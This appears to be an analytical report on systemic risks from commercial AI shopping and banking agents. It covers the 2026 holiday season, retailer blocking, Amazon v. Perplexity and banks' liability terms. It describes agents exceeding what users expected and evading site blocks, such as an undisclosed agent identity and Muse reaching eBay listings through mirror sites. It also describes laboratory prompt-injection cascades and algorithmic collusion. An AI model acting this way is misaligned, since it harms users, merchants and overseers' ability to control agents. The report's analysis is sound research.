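# AI Agents in Commerce: Systemic Risks, Oversight and the Case for International Coordination

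## What commercial AI agents are and when a risk is systemic

Commercial AI agents are programs that shop, negotiate, pay, set prices or trade for a person or firm, known as the principal. Each agent combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools that let it act on the outside world, such as a web browser or a payment card. The principal gives the agent a goal, and the agent works towards it in several steps, taking actions such as placing an order or moving money.

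Some regulators define agents more broadly. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), counts as agents all "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", including recommender systems with no language model. In March 2026 the same regulators judged that most agents in use still needed close supervision and handled only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

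An agent can fail its principal by buying the wrong thing or paying too much. It can also do what its principal asked and still contribute to problems in a market where thousands of other agents are doing the same.

### One purchase, three degrees of autonomy

Suppose a buyer wants a coffee grinder for under €120, delivered by Friday. An agent with the least autonomy compares shops and recommends a model, which the buyer then purchases. An agent with more autonomy fills the basket and waits for the buyer to approve the order, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. An agent with the most autonomy completes the purchase alone under a mandate, a recorded permission in which the buyer sets limits on amount, purpose and time in advance.

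AP2, an open technical standard for payments by agents, is a practical example of how mandates work. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer of the grinder would first review and sign the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The signed limits form an open mandate, which names the agent's cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then finds a grinder, and the shop returns a signed statement of the order. The agent signs a closed mandate for that one order, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) ties the two together. Before any money moves, the shop checks the order against the buyer's limits, and the company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment. The agent may not present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected. This rule is meant to stop it from buying several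 grinders on one permission.

When the buyer is present, the procedure is shorter because the buyer sees the exact order and signs it directly. Earlier AP2 documentation has a "Cart Mandate" for this case and an "Intent Mandate" for conditions set in advance. Ordinary payment systems are poorly suited to the second case. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, points out that they assume a human at the checkout and offer limited support for delegated authority or for evidence of what the user intended.

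*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sets out a finer scale of five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

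The line between approving and observing is less firm than it appears on the scale, because an agent whose user approves purchases without reading them is in practice acting alone. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from giving meaningless approvals. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of how UK and EU regulation copes with such systems, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people will stop exercising judgment and approve whatever the AI suggests.

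Autonomy is also separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows Feng and colleagues in defining capability as how well an agent performs on tests and autonomy as how far it acts without its user. A company can release a very capable agent that may only make recommendations, or a mediocre one that may make purchases without the user's approval.

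### Why these agents are harder to predict than older software

Software traded shares and set prices long before language models existed, and much of it followed fixed rules. A shop's repricing program might match the cheapest rival but never go below €90, and anyone who reads that rule can work out what the program will do. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, call such software deterministic and give a heating controller as their example. They contrast it with probabilistic agents, whose next action nobody can foresee because it depends on too many internal parameters, outside influences and possible states.

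An agent built on a language model adds a second source of uncertainty, its freedom to choose the means. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The buyer fixes the grinder, the price and the day, and the agent decides which shops to search, which reviews to trust and whether to enlist other AI systems, some of which may be untrustworthy. The agent's tolerance for risk can differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect. Its explanations of its choices are also unreliable, because a language model produces a plausible account of its reasoning whether or not the account is true. Reed and colleagues conclude that such agents are less predictable than human employees. Their argument is a legal one that draws on other people's research and includes no measurements of its own, but AP2 evidently reflects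 the same concern. It requires ordinary deterministic code for every check on a mandate and warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker".

These checks catch an agent that breaks its limits, but not one that makes a poor choice within them, such as buying a bad grinder for €119. A mandate also contains no information about what other agents are buying at the same time.

The contrast with older software also has limits. Some pricing programs already learn from results instead of following a fixed rule. And a program that is easy to predict on its own may be hard to predict when it interacts with other programs, as happened with automated trading in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

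### What makes a risk systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where, as Darius and colleagues explain, it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Such a collapse may be unlikely, but it is distinguished by its extent. In commerce, a risk is systemic if failures can spread or coincide so that a whole market or service stops working, not just one firm. Darius and colleagues also apply the term to slow damage across a society, such as political polarisation through social media. The narrower meaning is more useful for markets because it gives a test, which is whether the market or service still works. A million bad purchases scattered over a year are a consumer protection problem but not a systemic failure, because shops still sell and payments still clear.

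Certifying each agent as safe does not guarantee a safe market because, as Darius and colleagues explain, some effects arise only from interaction between the parts of a system and cannot be deduced from any part alone.

Two AI agents can each pass a test alone and still fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports a small experiment that shows this. The researchers trained one language model on the US custom of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian custom of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated traffic scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the special training failed twice. Each trained model followed the rule it had learned, so testing either one alone against that rule would have found nothing wrong. The researchers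 used versions of GPT-3.5, which were already old, and chose customs that were bound to clash, so the result doesn't show how often such failures would happen on a road or in a shop.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. The ambulance experiment is an example from traffic. In commerce, miscoordination is most likely when one principal uses several agents. The DRCF describes a travel system in which a supervising agent lets the flight-booking agents start only after the accommodation agents have finished. Without that supervision, one agent might book a hotel for the 12th and another a flight for the 14th, even though each booking is sensible on its own.

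Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Their commercial example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if many diners' agents do the same, restaurants look full while tables stand empty, and most diners would be better off if each agent had booked only one. Hammond and colleagues call this example very low-stakes. They also cite a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs.

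Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. In the standard case, rival sellers use software that keeps prices above the competitive level. When this happens without any agreement or message between them, economists call it tacit collusion, and they have looked for it among German petrol stations. The developers need not intend it, because a program that learns from its profits may settle on high prices.

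These categories apply to more than one part of the economy. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply all three to a market that hardly exists yet, in which agents for authors and agents for AI companies would bargain over licences. They treat each as a market failure that supervision should correct before the harm becomes systemic.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion also respond differently to progress in AI. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at anticipating one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may even grow, because these stem from agents' incentives, and more capable agents are better at acting on them. This difference matters because progress is fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from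 the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Correlated behaviour and cascades

None of these failures is systemic by itself. A double-booked restaurant, for example, is a nuisance. A whole market would stop only if many agents failed at once or one agent's failure spread to others.

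Correlated behaviour, or herding, means that many agents do the same thing at the same time because they share models, data or instructions, even if they have no contact with each other. Testing agents one at a time misses this risk because an agent can have the same failure rate whether it fails independently or at the same time as the others. For example, if 10,000 shopping agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error on any given day and the errors are independent, about ten agents fail per day, give or take three, and a day with fifty failures practically never happens. If all 10,000 instead run on one model with a flaw that the same rare condition triggers in every copy, the average is still ten failures per day, but all 10,000 agents fail together on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days.

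Real markets will fall somewhere between the two. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only well-funded companies can afford to train the best ones, and they add that the models' training data overlap heavily. They also note that new developers had begun to produce strong models more cheaply, which tends to reduce this concentration. Their remedies include using a greater variety of models and releasing updates gradually, so that a flaw reaches some agents before it reaches all.

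In a cascade, one agent's action or error triggers the next agent's. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and checked after each pass how many factual questions could still be answered correctly from the text. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though no one intended to distort the articles. That figure does not apply to a purchase that passes from a shopping agent to a seller's agent to a delivery agent, because the chain is shorter and has better records, but errors might still build up in the same way.

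Attackers can start cascades on purpose. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, to change what the agent does. Lee and Tiwari (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues describe, showed that such text can copy itself, with each compromised agent forwarding the instructions to others. Gu and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a single doctored image in simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, so making a network a thousand times larger would add just a fixed number of steps. These are laboratory results, but they suggest how the two mechanisms could combine, since an instruction that works on one agent is more likely to work on the next if both run on the same model.

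### What overseers must be able to do

"Coordination" has two meanings in debates about these risks. Agents coordinate by fitting their actions together. A travel company wants its booking agents to do this, but a competition authority does not want rival sellers to. Oversight bodies coordinate by sharing information and acting jointly, which they need to do even within one country. The DRCF points out that a single retail assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation and competition at once. In the UK, four different regulators handle these areas.

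Overseers first need to be able to see what agents do. Single transactions can be traced, at least on paper. The UK's data protection regulator requires traceable logs, and AP2 produces signed mandates and receipts that the parties can bring together in a dispute. But those records are held by the agents, shops and payment companies involved, and AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving them to others. To notice that 10,000 agents have begun to act alike, someone has to monitor records across many firms as it happens.

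An overseer must also attribute an action to someone who can be held responsible for it. A signed mandate helps by showing what the buyer permitted, but it does not show why the agent went wrong. Reed and colleagues trace a supply chain from the developer who trains the model, through one or more companies that adapt it, to the firm that uses it, and find that nobody along the chain has a complete picture. The developer does not know how others will use the model, and the firm using it may not know its weaknesses. Harm is even harder to attribute when it comes from interaction between agents. The DRCF warns that harmful behaviour can arise at the level of the network even if every individual agent looks benign, so there may be no faulty agent to identify.

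Finally, an overseer must be able to stop agents in time. The DRCF wants clear thresholds at which an agent has to ask for human approval, and a mandate that expires quickly at least limits how long a mistake can continue. Feng and colleagues give their observer an emergency off switch but leave open what should happen after someone presses it. An agent stopped midway through booking a trip may have paid for the flight but not yet booked the hotel. All three measures work on one agent at a time. Halting thousands of agents that belong to hundreds of firms would take an authority that can reach all of those firms quickly. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event, which much current regulation relies on, no longer works for managing risk once the AI acts autonomously.

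## Shopping agents in the 2026 holiday season

By late November 2026, a buyer in the United States could ask any of several agents to find that coffee grinder. Meta and OpenAI offered personal agents that shopped across the web. Amazon and Walmart ran assistants inside their own stores, and Google had opened its chatbot Gemini to partner retailers, including Walmart.

### What was on sale

Meta released Muse in September as a free assistant that browses and buys for its user. People give it card numbers and home addresses so it can book flights or reserve tables (Mousicos, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Agents cost more to run than chatbots, and Meta hopes to cover the cost with fees on the purchases its agents complete (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026). That gives Meta a reason to prefer an agent that buys over one that only advises.

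OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to people paying $20 a month on December 2, two days after Cyber Monday, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). In November it also unveiled Wallet, which connects agents to American Express, Visa and Mastercard. With Wallet, an agent can complete a purchase within limits set by the customer, as Wahba explains in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). This is purchase by mandate, the most autonomous of the three ways to buy the grinder.

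Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) describes two of Amazon's own products. Rufus recommends items and manages the shopper's basket, and Buy For Me lets people shop from other brands without leaving Amazon's app. When Amazon began testing Buy For Me in April 2025, the agent went through the brand's site and then sent the shopper a note to approve the purchase, according to The Shortcut's *Visa is testing AI agents that automatically shop for you*.

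Walmart lets customers start shopping on other platforms but has them complete the purchase with Walmart. For example, if a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

Retailers earn from such assistants mainly by selling more goods. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of its business. Walmart reported that Sparky's users spent 35% more per order than its average customer, although people with long shopping lists may be more likely to open Sparky.

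### How much agents bought

From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it had processed over the same days of 2025. Landymore, who takes both dollar figures from the New York Times, considers the agents' share barely a rounding error.

The comparison is rough because it sets one year's agent orders against the previous year's total. It also leaves out agent orders that other companies process, though Stripe is well placed to count purchases made through Link, its wallet that connects AI assistants to bank accounts. Visa predicted in December 2025 that agents would complete millions of purchases by the 2026 holidays, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Visa signals AI checkout could soon go mainstream* (2025). If orders averaged $50, Stripe's $20 million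 would be 400,000 purchases, but that covers only one processor over four days, so it doesn't settle whether Visa was right.

AI assistants also accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain, published in November and cited by Wahba. Visits to US retail sites referred by AI tools rose 393% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but from a small base. Most of these visitors are people who followed a chatbot's link, so their number is better evidence that shoppers use AI for advice than that AI agents make purchases.

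The agents that did visit shops mostly browsed. Mousicos reports data from the security firm HUMAN in which Muse, a month after its release, accounted for an average of 72% of daily requests from AI agents. Of these requests, 84% went to product and search pages. People use AI in much the same way. PYMNTS estimates that about 61 million US consumers begin their product research with AI, but it found that 59.7% of people who had bought something with AI's help completed their latest such purchase on Amazon's site.

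Trust is one reason. By Wahba's figures, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. Another survey, commissioned by Visa and reported in the trade magazine Chain Store Age, measured comfort instead of trust. It found that 58% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent comparing prices and 38% with AI completing a purchase. Six in ten would not let it spend any amount without their approval. The percentages evidently depend on the question, but both surveys found far more support for AI advice than for AI purchases.

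People may also not want help with shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, says it's "not really a problem to be solved". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replies that the technology is three months old and that people who try it seem to come back. Stripe profits if they do, but his point about age is fair, since Wallet was only weeks old on Black Friday and the cheaper subscription to Dots did not yet exist.

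### Visa's test of 22 agents

Some evidence supports shoppers who hesitate to use AI agents. In autumn 2026, Visa instructed 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Wahba reports that 57% of the trips ended well, or about 190 out of 330. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether a television had to work with video games.

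Visa counted a trip as a success if the agent bought something that matched the shopper's needs or merely suggested something suitable. The share of trips that ended in a correct purchase may therefore be well below 57%. Suitability is also partly subjective, and a stricter judge would have passed fewer trips.

Visa has a stake in shopping agents. By the end of 2025, it was working with more than 100 partners on payments by agents, and more than 20 agents and companies that support them were connecting directly to its service, Visa Intelligent Commerce. In a separate essay on trust, Visa argues that shoppers, agents and sellers need to be able to identify one another, and that people will want reliable purchases with a human in the loop before they accept full autonomy. A test in which agents look useful but unreliable fits that argument. But Visa had also forecast millions of purchases,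 so it had little to gain from exaggerating how often agents fail, and the poor result is probably not a marketing invention.

Systemic risk depends partly on whether the 22 agents failed on the same trips, as agents built on similar models might, or on different ones. An average of 57% could result from either pattern.

### Why economists expect agents to matter anyway

The economic case for agents is that they could reduce transaction costs, the time and effort people spend finding, comparing and bargaining before they buy. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi, Ben Manning and colleagues argue that the reduction could be drastic. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who proposed in 1937 that transaction costs shape how firms and markets are organised.

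An agent can compare thousands of offers and negotiate with several sellers at once, as LaMontagne explains in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, a summary of the paper for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. It can also do work that people now skip because the saving isn't worth their time, such as comparing insurance policies or renegotiating a lease. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents first in markets where they already pay a human, such as an estate agent, recruiter or insurance broker, to do the work. In these markets the stakes are high and the seller knows more than the buyer.

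Choosing a television on Black Friday is fairly simple compared with choosing insurance or housing. The buyer can read reviews, and many people enjoy looking. If Shahidi and colleagues are right, holiday shopping is one of the less favourable places for agents to start, and low sales through agents there are weak evidence about how they will do in insurance or housing.

They also expect the same fall in costs to cause congestion. Suppose 100 homeowners each need a plumber in a town with 50 plumbers. If each homeowner asks three plumbers for a quote, a plumber receives six requests on average. If each homeowner has an agent that asks all 50, every plumber receives 100 requests, but there are still only 100 jobs. The plumbers must then ignore most requests, charge for quotes or buy agents of their own to reply. Quotes become harder to get, even though each homeowner's agent has done what it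 was asked to do. The diners whose assistants reserved every table in town had the same problem.

Agents can cause this kind of congestion without buying anything. An agent that looks at 200 product pages and buys nothing uses a shop's servers but adds nothing to Stripe's total. HUMAN's data are consistent with this, since most of Muse's requests went to product and search pages. However, less than 1% of traffic is not a burden for a large retailer.

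### Why some retailers block outside agents

Retailers disagree about whether to allow shopping agents on their sites. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other merchants, welcomed Muse in September, while Amazon banned it. Other retailers fall in between, according to PYMNTS. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout.

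Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. When Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday, September 20, and Muse's users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so people see products unrelated to their shopping history. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

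An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly reasonable, because a shop that admits outside agents has to deal with their errors and loses some control over what its customers see. But Amazon also sells its own agents. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued over similar conduct, argues that Amazon's real aim is to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon could have both motives, and the block would look the same in either case. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

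eBay's rule is closer to the idea of a human in the loop. Its user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and other bots that place orders without human review, as Apetrei reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026). For a while Muse could still browse. Then a reader of the technology site The Verge, who had used Muse for weeks to compile a daily list of watches, found that it could no longer open the listings. When the site's journalists tried other searches in November, Muse sometimes sent them to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. That is arguably worse for the buyer than either access or a clean refusal, since a copied listing may be out of date or planted by a fraudster.

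### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity let the Assistant shop there anyway, and chose not to identify it with a user-agent string, a short piece of text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

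Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court put the order on hold within days, so it never took full effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

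On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who accesses Amazon when the Assistant shops.

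Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages as any browser would. Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user enters Amazon's computers with its help. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals, as accomplices to Perplexity's unauthorised access.

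Smith kept the opinion narrow, leaving open whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself enters the shop's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. An agent that visits Amazon from its maker's servers, rather than from a browser on the shopper's machine, would raise the first question directly. The ruling also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users, but, as Rijo writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Amazon cannot use the computer crime laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's machine.

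Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised by MLex (2026), it called agents "potentially destructive" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard the public against their "rogue actions and unintended consequences". This is close to a systemic-risk argument in which the shop acts as the safeguard. Amazon had little evidence for it, since only one of the security risks its expert had described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon also said that the Assistant made shopping in its store worse. Smith called that harm abstract, and found it just as unclear how far shoppers who had chosen to use the Assistant would hold it responsible.

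In the latest ruling, on September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's request and left the August decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that this complaint and the block on Muse both rely on contract law, the route Smith had left open, instead of hacking law.

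### What blocking does to competition and visibility

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents, which belong to the platform, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out, from "bring-your-own" agents, which belong to the user and work across shops. The platform's agent is convenient and has better data, but the platform has reasons to favour its own products and may never show a rival's. Blocking determines which kind a shopper can use. When Amazon blocks Muse, a buyer who wants an agent on Amazon has to use Amazon's, and Muse has to compare coffee grinders without prices from the store where most AI-assisted purchases are completed.

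Amazon's block on shopping agents weakens the main benefit economists expect from them, because a comparison that omits the largest shop puts little pressure on that shop's prices. Amazon could still lose sales if shoppers moved to stores that admit their agents, such as those on Shopify. At $20 million in orders, hardly anyone is moving, so Amazon loses almost nothing today. Shahidi expects choices about access to be hard to reverse once they become defaults, and retailers are making those choices while they lose almost nothing by refusing agents.

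Blocking also makes agents harder to count. As the Perplexity case shows, a shop can exclude an agent that identifies itself, but one that doesn't may pass for a person. More blocking therefore gives makers more reason not to identify their agents, which makes figures for agents' share of traffic less reliable. The August ruling did not remove that incentive, since it found that Perplexity was unlikely to have violated the hacking law. The true share may therefore be higher than Bain's figure, though nobody can say by how much.

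Under negotiated access, by contrast, when Sparky takes over a basket from Gemini, Walmart and Google both know that an AI system took part, and each can keep a record. But private firms hold these records, and each firm sees only part of the activity. Stripe, for example, sees some of the payments, and HUMAN sees some of the page requests.

Amazon blocked Muse from a very large store without waiting for a court. That power would have been useful if a faulty update had caused Muse to place thousands of mistaken orders. But Amazon uses it to protect itself, and an agent blocked by one store can still go to others.

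### Whether low sales defeat the worry

The evidence from the 2026 season suggests that shopping agents are not currently a systemic risk. If every agent order that Stripe recorded had been a mistake, shops would have had to take back $20 million of goods in a season for which the National Retail Federation forecast more than $1 trillion in sales. Shops would still have made sales, and payments would still have cleared. Individual buyers could have lost money, but who repays them is a question of consumer protection and bank liability.

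Sceptics can also argue that the worry depends on growth that may never come. Visa's poor test results may improve as models do, but shoppers may remain unwilling to let agents buy without asking. Six in ten people in Visa's survey would not let an agent spend anything without approval. If most shoppers keep that rule, agents will mostly fill baskets and leave the final decision to a person.

The low volume of agent purchases may only postpone the worry, because it could grow quickly. At the end of 2025, Visa's partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases in controlled trials. A year later, Stripe alone recorded $20 million in agent orders in four days. Those orders would have to grow twentyfold to reach 1% of Stripe's 2025 holiday payments, which would take a little over four years if they doubled annually and about sixteen months if they grew tenfold each year. Nobody knows which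 rate is more realistic, because these products have been available for only one holiday season.

Agent traffic is already concentrated, though its volume is still low. Within weeks of its release, Muse made up 72% of the agent requests in HUMAN's data. That share may fall as Dots spreads, but for now a flaw in one company's product would affect most shopping agents in use. Hammond and colleagues feared that agents built on a few similar models would behave in correlated ways, and many of these agents are the same product.

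AI also already influences purchases that people make themselves, which figures for sales by agents leave out. Padraig Nolan, writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that AI is beginning to decide which options people see and compare, although it does not yet fully control payments. Kearney's $12 billion figure for Amazon's assistant averages about $130 million over four days, more than six times what Stripe recorded for agents over the busiest four days of the year. If millions of people ask similar models which television to buy and receive similar answers, demand can concentrate on one product even though a person approves every order and Stripe would count none of the purchases as an agent's.

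## Agents in bank accounts and the rules for letting them pay

An agent with a stored card can spend up to the card's limit, but one with its user's bank login can also reach the savings account. On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that large US banks were finding agents logged in to customers' accounts. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the banks had not vetted these agents and were rushing to block them and rewrite their terms of service.

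### How the agents got in

Customers typically gave the agents a username and password, as Mills also explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, and the agents logged in as their users would. Most banks forbid this by requiring customers to log in themselves. When banks call an agent "unauthorised", they therefore usually mean that the customer has given it access but the bank has not approved it.

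According to Mills, banks tracked some agents that did more than view accounts. These agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The banks could not tell whether an agent was really acting independently, because they saw its actions but not the user's request. A user who tells an agent to get an overdraft fee refunded may not expect it to phone the bank, but the call would be one way of doing what the user asked.

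Banks struggle to tell agents from people partly because many check identity only at login, says Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An agent with the right password passes the check, and if it runs on the customer's own phone or laptop, the device and internet address look familiar too. Athinathan adds that rules limit how freely banks can share fraud signals, so what one bank learns about an agent may not reach other banks. One executive told Mills that their bank had trouble telling an invited agent from one that had gained access on its own.

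Most of the alarming detail comes from people Mills does not name, including the executives who called the situation horrifying and the sources who said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. On the record, a spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said only that customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts of Morgan Stanley can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution, and an agent that a customer lets in is not necessarily rogue.

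The episode is good evidence that agents were using bank accounts without the banks' consent. Mills doesn't say how many accounts were affected and reports no stolen or misdirected money, so the evidence that the agents were doing damage is weak.

Most banks already allow read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money, or are moving towards it. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had this access for years, and customers don't need to share a password to grant it. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for example, the customer authorises the bank to send data to a chosen company until the customer tells it to stop. Read-only access is enough for an agent that gives advice, but not for one that pays bills. Until banks offer something between read-only access and a full login, customers who want an agent to pay their bills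 will be tempted to share their password.

### New terms put the losses on customers

Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens changed their terms in November so that customers bear the losses their agents cause, as JPMorgan and Bank of America had done earlier. Citi now treats everything an agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent.

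Wells Fargo's new online access terms took effect on November 24, three days before Black Friday. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is stricter. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes it as saying that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not monitor what agents do, and the customer is responsible even if the agent acted on manipulated inputs, such as a prompt injection. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must notify the bank and keep evidence that they did so, and they remain responsible for the agent's actions until the bank receives the notice.

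Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for every transaction by a person they had given access to the account, including those "you did not want or intend". The November terms extend this rule to software. A customer can sue a bookkeeper who misuses an account, but an AI agent has no money to recover, and a claim against its maker is much harder to bring.

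The banks have a reasonable case. If a bank had to refund every mistake by every agent, it would in effect insure products from Meta or OpenAI that it did not choose and cannot inspect. But banks also compete with these products. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that several of the largest banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Amazon was in a similar position when it blocked Muse.

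### What US law says about unauthorised transfers

Wells Fargo's liability clauses apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", so their effect depends on what federal law already guarantees. For bank transfers and debit cards, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a lobby group for retail banks, describes its protections. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. A customer who misses that deadline but reports within 60 days loses at most $500, and after 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, and if it can't, the customer owes nothing. These protections generally cover personal accounts but not business ones.

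Customers may lose the protection of the caps if they give another person what the law calls an access device, such as a card, and that person goes beyond what they allowed. Wells Fargo's May agreement counts a username and password as an access device. The exception ends once the customer tells the bank that the other person no longer has permission, and it does not cover access obtained through fraud or robbery.

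The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether a customer who connects an AI agent has handed over an access device in this sense. Either answer could leave the customer with the loss. If the law treats an agent like a person who borrowed the login, the exception applies. If it treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Assistant under the hacking law, the customer arguably made the transfer herself and so authorised it.

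A customer whose agent was hacked has a stronger case, because a thief made the transfer using a login obtained by fraud. Citi's and Wells Fargo's terms make the customer bear even this kind of loss, and this is where they seem most likely to conflict with Regulation E. Lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

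Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, however late they report it. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so, and an agent with permission to shop may well have that authority. The big card networks' rules go beyond the law by freeing cardholders from all liability for unauthorised transactions and providing for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant.

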